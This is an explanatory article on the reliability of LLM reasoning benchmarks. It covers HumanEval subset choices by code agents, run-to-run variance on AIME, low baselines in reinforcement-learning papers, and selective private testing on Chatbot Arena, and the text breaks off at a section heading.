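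*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) improves voting without any training. Its method cuts each solution off three-quarters of the way through, has the model finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that come up both times, because correct answers are more likely to reappear. When GPT-OSS-120B, a large open reasoning model from OpenAI, worked on olympiad science problems, 66.0% of its correct answers reappeared, compared with 22.3% of its wrong ones.

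A simple case shows why this can rescue a minority answer. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model is right with probability π. Let *r* be the chance that a right answer reappears and *w* the chance that a wrong one does. Solutions that change their answer give equal weight to both sides, so only the repeated answers matter. With enough samples, the right answer wins if

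π*r* > (1 − π)*w*, or equivalently π > *w* / (*r* + *w*).

The figures above give a threshold of 0.223 / 0.883, or about 25%, compared with 50% for ordinary voting. Real questions have more than two possible answers and the rates vary between questions, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

Iwase and colleagues counted the tokens in the regenerated endings. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, their method achieved almost all of voting's gain with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. They also give a figure of "up to 21×" in the abstract, which is the best of the 20 results. They tried three weighting formulas and used the steepest for the headline figures, though all three generally helped. In one combination, a 30-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME, the chosen formula needed more tokens than voting because voting already did very well there.

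In the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, tree search with GPT-4 beat voting by a wide margin on the Game of 24, even with the same budget, because voting stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, tree search did considerably worse than voting. Performance also fell steeply when random ratings replaced the model's ratings of partial solutions, so the ratings helped. Tree search suits puzzles like this one, where a capable model can recognise a dead end.

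Voting can be a poor baseline for very small models, so beating it there may be weak evidence that a method works. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five-sample votes on models with a billion parameters or fewer. Voting changed a right answer to a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions, and in one of eight settings it scored 3 points less than a single greedy answer. The models gave about three or four different answers in five samples per question, so two matching wrong answers were often enough to win.

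### How far the evidence reaches into current reasoning models

These methods may help reasoning models less than other models. *Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025) compared several methods on open reasoning models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1. Voting generally matched or beat best-of-N and repeated revision, and extra computation brought only small improvements. However, revision beat voting on every task for Llama-3.3-70B, which has no special training in reasoning. The methods that used the most computation were run only once, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one is better.

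The closest 2026 test on a commercial model, *Thinking Costs Tokens* by Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to answer 1,000 questions about financial reports. One system looked up evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned its search, wrote one or more candidate answers, and had a program check the arithmetic and citations without seeing the correct answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, weighted by price, the second system used up its budget on planning and scored 0.1%, against 18% for the first. It scored higher than the first with 1,500 tokens (24% against 20.6%) and with 42,000 (about 44% against 40%).

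The gain from structure and external checking is real, but it doesn't show that the system beats plain sampling. The simpler system could make only one call and write at most 256 tokens, however large its budget, so the two systems had equal limits but didn't use equal amounts. Nolasque and colleagues did not test a majority vote, which they acknowledge might interact with the budget.

None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because frontier models make so few mistakes on the usual benchmarks that debate has little to correct. A fair test would need harder questions and more than one baseline, since a reasoning model can also use extra tokens to think longer in a single attempt. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a single model with ten times the usual output limit was about as accurate as a debate and used a fraction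 of the compute.

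## Code agents scored on different parts of HumanEval

Comparing two methods at equal cost is fair only if both answer the same questions. Three well-known coding agents from 2023 and 2024 have published scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval, but each team ran a slightly different version. A coding agent calls a language model repeatedly and acts on the output, for example by running the code and feeding back the errors.

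### Three problems without example tests

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They were written by hand because the models' training data already contained solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem gives the opening of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Problems have an average of 7.7 hidden tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. Most descriptions contain example tests, which show the expected output for a sample input.

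A plain language model can only read the examples in a HumanEval problem, while an agent can run its program on them and try again if one fails. This is a fair use of feedback, because a user would have the same examples. But three of the 164 problems have no examples for the agent to test its program on.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran three agents and found that each team had handled the gap differently:

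- Shinn and colleagues left out the three problems when they tested Reflexion, and used the other 161 without reporting this.
- Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, built a search known as LATS. It writes several programs at each step, runs tests on them and continues from the most promising. They left out the same three problems and a fourth that had caused an execution error, and did not report this either. For some problems they also ran only part of the hidden tests, so a wrong program could pass.
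- Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, built a debugger called LDB. It runs a failing program block by block, records the variables after each block and asks a model which block is wrong. They wrote example tests for the three problems and kept all 164.

Papers with Code, a website that ranked published results, listed LATS and LDB alongside standalone language models as if all had been tested on the same problems. Reflexion was not on that list in April 2024, but other papers copied its score into their own tables.

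### How much three problems can change

Reflexion's published score of 91.0% equals about 146.5 of 161 problems. The score must be rounded, since the number of solved problems has to be whole. On the full set of 164, Reflexion would have scored between 89.3% (146.5/164), if it had failed all three missing problems, and 91.2% (149.5/164), if it had solved them all. Leaving them out therefore added at most 1.7 points.

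The sampling error is larger than that. For a score p on n problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.91 × 0.09/164), or about 2.2 points. The score would typically vary by roughly this much on another 164 problems of the same kind.

The missing problems cannot explain Reflexion's gain either. GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%, which matches 129 of 161 problems but no whole number out of 164, so both scores probably come from the same 161 problems. Even if GPT-4 had solved all three missing problems and Reflexion none, the gain would have been about 9 points instead of 11. Zhong and colleagues later scored the programs that Reflexion's team had published and got 91.5%, or 150 of 164, so leaving out the three problems may not have helped Reflexion at all.

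LATS originally scored 94.4%, or 151 of 160, which would be between 92.1% and 94.5% on the full set, depending on the four missing problems. In a June 2024 revision of the paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote example tests for the three problems and reported 92.7% on all 164. According to a footnote, some of the baselines use 161. The GPT-3.5 scores do not seem to have been updated, since LATS's 83.8% matches 134 of 160 but no whole number out of 164.

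When scores are close, a few problems can still change which agent ranks higher, because each is worth 0.6 points. *L2MAC* (2023) reports 90.2% for another agent built on GPT-4 and takes its competitors' scores from their papers and a leaderboard. Reflexion's 91.0% is higher, but its score on the full set could be lower than 90.2%. *CODESIM* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2025) lists 80.1% for GPT-4 and 91.0% for Reflexion in a table of full-set scores without noting the difference in problem sets. In July 2026, *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* still cited the 91% without mentioning that it came from 161 problems.

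### Retry, warming and escalation

Kapoor and colleagues found much larger effects when they compared the agents with three simple baselines. All three run the example tests and stop at the first program that passes.

**Retry** calls the same model up to five times at temperature zero. This can work because a model's outputs vary slightly even at that setting. **Warming** also allows five attempts but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, so that later attempts differ more. **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model and then tries three that cost more, ending with GPT-4.

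Kapoor and colleagues ran every system five times on all 164 problems, using an April 2024 version of GPT-4. In the table, "published" means the score in the agent's original paper, and the GPT-4 figure in that column comes from the LDB paper.

| System | Published | Mean of five reruns | Lowest and highest | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
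| Retry | – | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Warming | – | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | – | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writes and GPT-3.5 debugs | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| LDB, Reflexion writes and GPT-3.5 debugs | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% | $4.19 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writes and debugs | – | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
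| LATS | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

Warming was as accurate as the best agent, LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, for less than half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored 5 points lower. Reflexion and LATS both scored slightly lower on average than a single attempt by GPT-4, although the ranges overlap.

Escalation was less accurate than GPT-4 alone. It sometimes stopped too early, when a cheap model's program passed the examples but would fail a hidden test. Stroebl and colleagues found the same weakness in imperfect checkers. But escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5, which averaged 80.2%, and cost less than half as much.

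The newer models might have seen HumanEval in training, so Kapoor and colleagues repeated the comparison with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023. Warming (90.6%) again scored about the same as the best version of LDB (91.2%), while Reflexion scored 80.2% and GPT-4 alone 86.5%. Islam and colleagues found that GPT-4o also scored lower with Reflexion (87.2%) than when they simply asked it for the program (90.2%).

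These results suggest that most of the agents' gains on HumanEval come from running the example tests and trying again, but they do not show that debugging or reflection is useless. The revised LDB paper compares LDB with a baseline much like retry, in which GPT-3.5 wrote new programs until one passed the examples, and LDB was ahead after ten rounds. That comparison matched the number of rounds but not the cost, and each round of LDB needs at least two model calls. Kapoor and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that such techniques may help more on harder programming tasks.

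### Published scores outside the range of the reruns

Kapoor and colleagues reran six agent set-ups that had published scores, the four in the table and two with GPT-3.5, five times each. Four of the six published scores were higher than the best of the corresponding reruns, though Reflexion's was only 0.1 points higher. If a published score were one more run of the same system, it would beat all five reruns about one time in six, so about one of the six published scores should have done so.

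Kapoor and colleagues attribute about 3 points of the 6.4-point gap for LATS to the hidden tests that its authors had not run. Their reruns may also have put LATS at a disadvantage, because they generated three programs at each step, on the LATS authors' advice, while the revised LATS paper describes five. The original papers also used earlier versions of GPT-4, and prompts that suited those versions may have worked less well with a later one.

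The largest discrepancy was in a baseline. The original LDB paper reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, almost 13 points below the worst rerun. LDB's 89.6% was a gain of 14.6 points over that baseline. The revised paper reports 87.2% for GPT-4 and the same 89.6% for LDB, which reduces the gain to 2.4 points, or four problems. A difference in model version does not easily explain the original 75.0%, since even the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 86.5% in the reruns.

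The LDB paper also attributed the Reflexion programs behind its 95.1% result to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 had written them. This made the result look as though it came entirely from the cheaper model. Correcting the baseline and the attribution changes what the paper shows far more than the three extra problems do.

### Samples of a hundred questions

Some papers on reasoning methods use a much smaller part of a benchmark. The debate score of 85% that Du and colleagues reported came from 100 grade-school problems, with a margin of ±3.5 points. That is about one standard error, so a 95% margin would be about 7 points either way. With all 1,319 problems, which Huang and colleagues used, the standard error falls to about one point. (Some benchmarks are this small even in full. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, split between two exams.)

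How the researchers chose the questions matters a great deal when the sample is this small. On HumanEval, the best and worst cases for the missing problems differ by only 1.8 points. But if 85 of 100 questions drawn from a set of 1,319 are right and nobody knows how the researchers picked them, accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 6% to 99%. The 7-point margin is justified only if the researchers picked the questions at random.

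Samples of this size have become a convention. *CortexDebate*, a 2025 paper on a debate method of the same name, uses 100 examples per data set and cites earlier debate papers as precedent. It reports averages over three runs, but all three use the same 100 examples, so they show how much the model's answers vary but not how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. It also reports similar results from larger tests on four of the harder data sets.

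Scores from different small samples can be mixed up, as can scores from different versions of HumanEval. Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on 50 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and reported success rates of 38.0% for LATS and 35.0% for Reflexion. A single run on 50 tasks cannot produce 35.0%, because that would be 17.5 tasks. Shinn and colleagues had used 100 WebShop tasks, so the figure may come from their paper. The 3-point difference equals one and a half tasks out of 50.

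### Random, cost-driven and outcome-driven subsets

Cost is often a good reason to use fewer questions. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that one run of SWE-bench, a set of more than 2,000 real software problems, would cost over $8,000 with an agent that spends $4 per task. But a limited budget only explains how many questions the researchers used, not why they chose those particular ones.

The simplest fair way to choose a subset of problems is to draw it at random. Zhou and colleagues did this for two other benchmarks, with 100 questions from HotpotQA and 397 problems from MBPP. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), another paper on debate, used one sample of 200 questions to choose the temperature and a separate 200 to measure accuracy, so the temperature could not be tuned to the questions that produced the final score.

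Researchers can also save money by using a fixed rule to choose benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses the scores of earlier models to find a few benchmarks that best predict the results on all the others. Researchers choose the benchmarks before running the new model, so its results cannot influence the choice. The method selects whole benchmarks, not individual questions, and it assumes that new scores will follow the old patterns, which may not hold for a reasoning method that helps with only one kind of task.

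An outcome-driven subset, which researchers choose after seeing results, can produce a false gain. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It fails about 40 of them on the first run, and the researchers keep those 40 as a "hard" set, on which the model's recorded score is 0%. On a second try, the same model will solve about 24 of them, so any method that includes a second attempt will seem to work very well. Running the baseline again on the chosen problems removes this effect. The 50 Rust problems in the Reflexion paper were the hardest in HumanEval, but GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them, so they were not simply the problems it had just failed.

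Excluding problems for technical reasons can make the exclusions depend on the outcome, even if no one intends it, because a problem that crashes or stalls an agent is often one it would have failed. In the reruns with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, LATS was still running on one HumanEval problem after five hours. This problem was one of the four that Zhou and colleagues had left out. Kapoor and colleagues marked it as wrong but left its time and cost out of their totals.

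The same problem arises when researchers drop a whole benchmark because a method did badly on it. Shinn and colleagues stopped their WebShop test after four rounds because Reflexion showed no sign of improving, but reported the failure in an appendix.

To tell these cases apart, readers need to know how many questions the authors left out, what rule they used and whether they fixed it before seeing any results. For a random sample, authors can publish the list of questions or the seed so that others can check the draw. For exclusions, they can also report the score with every missing question counted as wrong, which takes no extra computing. Reflexion would have scored 89.3% this way, and LATS 92.1%. Sometimes the reason for an exclusion is also missing. Kapoor and colleagues could not work out why the developers of STeP, an agent that operates websites, removed eight of the 812 tasks in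 the WebArena benchmark.

Running the remaining questions is a stronger check than stating a rule, because the rule could have been written after someone looked at the results. For HumanEval, this check would have required running three or four more problems.

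## Thirty exam questions and the gains that did not repeat

Running every question in a benchmark avoids having to choose a subset, but the full benchmark can still be too small to give a reliable score. In 2025, many papers on mathematical reasoning reported results on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. Each question is worth about 3.3 percentage points, so three more correct answers raise the score by 10 points.

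### How far a score can move when the model stays the same

The binomial standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which was about 2.2 points for Reflexion on HumanEval. For 30% accuracy on 30 questions, it is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 8.4 points. A 95% margin of error is roughly twice the standard error, so a single score of 30% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14% to 46%.

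The 8.4 points combine two kinds of error. A model that samples its answers gets a different score each time it answers the same questions, and another set of 30 questions might have been easier or harder for it. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving question i, and p is the average of these chances, then

p(1 − p)/n = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n + (variance of pᵢ)/n.

The term with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the squared error from reruns, and the variance term is the squared error from the choice of questions. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each question, all of the error comes from reruns. A model that always solves the same nine questions and never solves the other 21 would score exactly 30% on every rerun, so all of the error would come from the choice of questions.

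Real models fall between these extremes. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 64 runs on AIME 2024 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill for short), a small open model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. It averaged 31.2%, but single runs scored from 20.0% to 43.3%. The standard deviation of the 64 published scores is 5.9 points, while the binomial formula gives a total error of 8.5. The squares of the run-to-run error and the error from the choice of questions add up to the square of the total, so the choice of questions accounts for √(8.5² − 5.9²), or about 6 points.

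If a team happened to use the lowest of these runs as its baseline and the highest as the result for its new method, it would report a 23-point gain from an unchanged model. That is unlikely, but the scores differ by 10 points or more in a third of all possible pairs of these runs.

Averaging several runs reduces the error from reruns but not the 6 points of error from the choice of questions. Ten runs reduce the rerun error from 5.9 points to about 1.9 (5.9/√10), and Zhu and colleagues calculated that a 90% margin of error of one point would require 93 runs. When two models answer the same questions, much of the error from the choice of questions cancels out of the difference between their scores, but a real gain on those 30 questions may still not carry over to others.

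The runs must also use different seeds. Zhu and colleagues picked 16 seeds and ran R1-Distill 16 times with each. The average for a given seed stopped changing after one or two runs, but the averages for the 16 seeds ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. A paper could therefore truthfully report an average of 16 same-seed runs that was hardly more reliable than a single run.

### Ten seeds on a standard set-up

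In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published reasoning models using the same software and type of hardware. They averaged results over ten seeds on each 30-question AIME and on the 40-question AMC set, and over three seeds on larger benchmarks. They used the best settings they found for each model and allowed long answers, up to 32,768 tokens for most models.

Developers trained most of these models further, through reinforcement learning or on worked solutions, and the models then answered each question in a single attempt, so they are not inference-time reasoning methods. But the developers measured gains the same way papers on debate or search do, by subtracting a baseline score from a new score on the same small exam. Random sampling, prompts and the choice of questions affect that difference in the same way whether the new score comes from a retrained model or from a procedure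 applied to an existing one.

Before comparing models, Hochlehnert and colleagues changed one setting at a time to see how much it mattered. The table gives the largest differences they found, and the last two rows are from Zhu and colleagues. Most models' results changed less than this.

| What changed | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|
| Temperature, between 0 and 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes the least probable tokens from sampling | 8 points |
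| The computer cluster that ran the model | 8 points |
| The evaluation software | 4.5 points |
| How the text of the exam describes its diagrams | 3.9 points |
| Whether the instruction comes before or after the question | 3.0 points |

Higher temperatures tended to give better scores but also made them less stable. A paper that runs its baseline at one temperature and its new method at another could therefore report the effect of temperature as a gain from the method.

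Some of the differences in the table are partly noise. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, five identical clusters would typically show a gap of 4 to 5 points between the highest and the lowest. The 8-point gap in the table suggests that hardware has some effect, but probably one smaller than 8 points. The comparison of evaluation software used two models and three seeds. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, while the other scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, a gap too small to distinguish reliably from chance with three seeds.

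Models trained to follow instructions scored highest with a prompt written for mathematics and their own chat template, the format that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Some base models, which have not had that training, may do better without a template, so using the same prompt for every model can favour one side of a comparison. A low limit on answer length also reduced scores by cutting off unfinished solutions.

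In their text, Hochlehnert and colleagues give standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. With 30 independent questions, the standard deviation can be at most √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9.1 points. Their main results list none above 8.9 for either AIME, so the larger figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs. Answers within a run may not always be independent, though. One base model's scores on the 500 problems of MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs, whereas independent answers would give about 2.2, so something seems to have affected many answers in the same run.

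### Which gains were larger than the rerun error

The standard deviations in the main results make it possible to check a gain by hand. R1-Distill averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs. Open-RS2, a version of it with additional reinforcement learning, averaged 31.3% with a standard deviation of 7.7. The standard error of the difference is

√(4.8²/10 + 7.7²/10) ≈ 2.9 points.

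The gain of 2.6 points is about 0.9 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it is more than about two standard errors. DeepScaleR, another model trained from R1-Distill by reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0% with a standard deviation of 6.6. Its gain of 8.3 points has a standard error of 2.6, so it is about 3.2 standard errors and counts as significant.

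The same calculation works for other models and for AIME 2025, on which R1-Distill averaged 22.3%. The table shows each model's gain over R1-Distill in points, with the gain in standard errors in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 (0.9) | +0.4 (0.2) |
| II-Thought | +3.3 (1.4) | +1.7 (0.8) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.6) | +1.7 (0.7) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (3.7) | +4.7 (2.3) |
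| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (3.2) | +8.0 (3.7) |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They concluded that only DeepScaleR was robustly better than R1-Distill across benchmarks. Their pass@k analysis shows a smaller DeepScaleR gain of 4.4 points on AIME 2025, presumably from different runs.

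They judged two of the other models more strictly than this table does. They list STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement and say that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, both models scored higher than R1-Distill by more than reruns would usually explain. The calculation here covers only rerun error, so it can show that a model is better on these 30 questions but not that it would be better on another exam. It also does not correct for testing several models.

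Reinforcement learning did more for base models, which started from lower scores, but some of those gains also appeared only on the older exam. From a baseline of 20.7%, the model LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero, trained from the same base model, gained 7.3 points on the first exam and 0.1 on the second. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting, meaning that the improvement is partly specific to familiar test questions. The 2024 questions were public when developers trained these models, and developers may have kept whichever version scored best on them. But Hochlehnert and colleagues also describe AIME 2025 as harder, so a real but modest improvement could show up less there.

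Open Reasoner-Zero was the strongest exception. Its developers trained it from the base model Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. It scored 19.7% on AIME 2024 and 15.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 3.3% and 0% for the base model and 12.3% and 7.3% for Qwen's own instruction-trained version. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, it beat the instruction-trained version on five of six benchmarks, although they write that it did so on all six. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, it scored 31.6% and the instruction-trained version scored 34.9%.

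Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, gave more consistent gains. OpenThinker, which was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, up from 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. Its successor, OpenThinker2, reached 53.0% and 41.0% on the same exams but did worse than OpenThinker on two benchmarks that its developers had not reported.

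### Baselines that started too low

Running more seeds does not correct a baseline that is too low in every run because of a poor prompt or faulty answer extraction. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven reinforcement-learning papers and found that most reported baselines below the model developer's official figures or the standardised results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, a team that also included Prabhu. In several papers, the trained model scored below these comparison figures for the same model before training.

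In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already warned about misleading gains. When they replaced the usual reward for correct answers with a coin toss, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. They suggested that training on random rewards strengthened the model's existing and useful tendency to reason by writing Python code.

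The reported baseline for the untrained model was 49.4%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5. A version trained only to put its answer in the expected format scored 63.2%, which is 13.8 points above the reported baseline but 1.1 points below the higher one.

Subtracting one score from the other is not quite fair, because the two come from different set-ups. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without rerunning the models, and a better prompt might have raised the trained model's score as well. Their audit shows that the papers had not established the size of their gains, but not that the training had no effect.

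In an appendix, Shao and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt. They gave the untrained model five prompts on MATH-500 and recorded how often a program could read its answer.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers the program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short label saying that this is a mathematics problem | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
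| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Latin filler raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Shao and colleagues had found that filler does not always help, so this example shows how sensitive the model is to its prompt rather than how to prompt it. The table also suggests that readable answers explain only part of the differences in accuracy, since the prompt with the most readable answers ranked third.

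They then repeated the training with each prompt. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes the results as robust across prompts. The appendix supports this in that training still improved the model from higher starting points. But models trained with the default prompt, the short label and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt ended at similar scores, so starting from 63.2% instead of 49.4% reduces the gain by about 14 points.

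Results again differed on the newer exam. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from training with random rewards and 15.3 from training with correct ones. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, rewards other than the correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues say in the February 2026 revision of their abstract that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

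Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three explanations: a feature of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing behavior, test questions in the training data, and the strength of the starting model. A test on MATH-500 supports the second explanation. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The studies used different prompts, models and training settings, so none of them rules out the other explanations.

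Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), directly tested how much of the gain from training comes from better formatting alone. The researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B whenever a program could find a final answer in its output, whether or not the answer was right. Its score on MATH-500 rose about 29 points from 36.0%. Rewarding the correct answer to a single problem added 7.4 more points, so roughly four-fifths of the total gain came without checking whether answers were right. The remaining points may reflect better reasoning, but the researchers reported results from the stage of training with the best average on the test benchmarks, which would have raised the scores somewhat by chance.

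*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used the same control to test a method that rewards a model for being confident in its answers. The method generally beat a reward for format alone. This comparison is more informative than one with an untrained model, because both models had a chance to learn where to put the answer.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) avoided the problem of different set-ups by scoring the same outputs twice. In one example, a base model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in the box that mathematics software uses to mark a final answer. Both were right, but a program that read only the box marked the base model wrong. On 500 science questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points with one that accepted either form.

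On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter base and trained models was 22.5 points when measured with scoring programs copied from public code. It was 4.0 points with Lyu's program, which applied the same rules to both models, so about 82% of the original gain came from answer format. That share was 77% when other language models read the answers. Lyu chose the prompts and some of the pairings between programs and tests, so these percentages do not apply directly to published results. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe showed almost no gain from format. On free-form mathematics, both base and trained models usually boxed their answers, and format had close to zero effect with programs that read the box.

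The order of the options in a multiple-choice test can also favour a model. Zhu and colleagues found that some open-source software always places the correct answer to GPQA questions first. Moving the correct answer to another position changed one small model's score by 12.4 points. If the correct answer is always first, any training or prompt that makes a model choose option A more often would raise its score.

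### Thirty runs of ten reasoning strategies

The studies above mostly re-tested trained models. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) instead tested inference-time methods. It applied ten strategies, including self-consistency, Reflexion and tree search, to one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and ran each strategy 30 times on six tasks. It also compared 12 models without any special strategy.

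The best strategy on HotpotQA was ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking up facts. It beat its nearest competitor, Fleet of Agents, a search that coordinates several copies of a model, in 77% of head-to-head runs. If a paper ran each strategy once, ReAct would fail to score higher about one time in four. If the scores follow a normal distribution, ReAct's average lead is about one standard deviation of a single run's score. Averaging ten runs of each strategy would then raise the chance of ranking them correctly to about 99%.

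Repeated runs make the ranking more reliable, but they don't correct other sources of unfairness in the comparison. Fleet of Agents had the highest average score across all six tasks, 45.5% against 30.4% for ReAct, but it cost more than five times as much, so some of that lead may come from extra computation. Self-consistency scored below a single chain of thought, 22.7% against 27.9%. This is unusual, and possibly happened because the tasks included programming and writing sonnets, where identical answers are rare and a vote has few matches to count.

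Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In several cases scores varied more at zero than at 0.7, even though a model at zero should always pick the most probable token. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the way commercial services group and process requests may change the results slightly. The retry baseline on HumanEval relied on the same kind of variation. A result reported from one run at temperature zero may therefore look exactly repeatable when it is not.

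Potatmitis and colleagues also improved the prompts and the code that parsed the answers. Average scores rose for every strategy, most of all for the simplest ones, but the results varied as much as before. A clearer prompt for a simple baseline can therefore remove part of an elaborate strategy's lead, an effect that averaging more runs would not have revealed.

They found one cause of the variation in tree search and two other search methods. On the Game of 24, they replaced the model's ratings of partial solutions with an oracle that identified which ones could still reach 24. Average scores rose and results varied less from run to run, so errors in the model's ratings had been leading some runs to pursue partial solutions that could not reach 24.

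## Reporting the best of many private variants

When a developer tests many versions of a method and publishes only the highest score, that score is usually partly due to luck. Averaging repeated runs makes each version's score more reliable but doesn't correct for this selection. The best-documented case involves whole models rather than reasoning methods, but selection affects the scores in the same way.

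### Meta's private tests before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of the time, and a 100-point lead to about 64%.

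*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing several unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, which let them publish one score and withhold the others. Singh and colleagues recorded about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and worked out which anonymous models belonged to which company. Google had 10. Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 27, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

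Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of these private models, so they ran a small test with their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues disclosed their stake in the result. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models* that eight of the paper's 13 authors were affiliated with Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, or with its research arm.

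LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena argued that helping developers find the version people prefer is a benefit. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this bias would disappear as new votes came in.

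LMArena's strongest objection was to a simulation in which private testing added far more to scores. The size of the boost depended on how widely Singh and colleagues assumed the variants' scores would vary, and their paper gives inconsistent figures for it. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the LMArena leaderboard with 1,417 points, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, but the ranked version had been optimised for conversation and was not the one people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports Meta's reply that it experiments with all kinds of versions, and notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. LMArena wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation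 clearer. AI News reported that several older models, including GPT-4o, outperformed the public version when LMArena tested it.

Voters probably really preferred one Maverick version to the other, so more votes would not have closed the gap between them. Luck in choosing among variants is a separate source of error, and its size can be calculated.

### How far the best of several scores exceeds the truth

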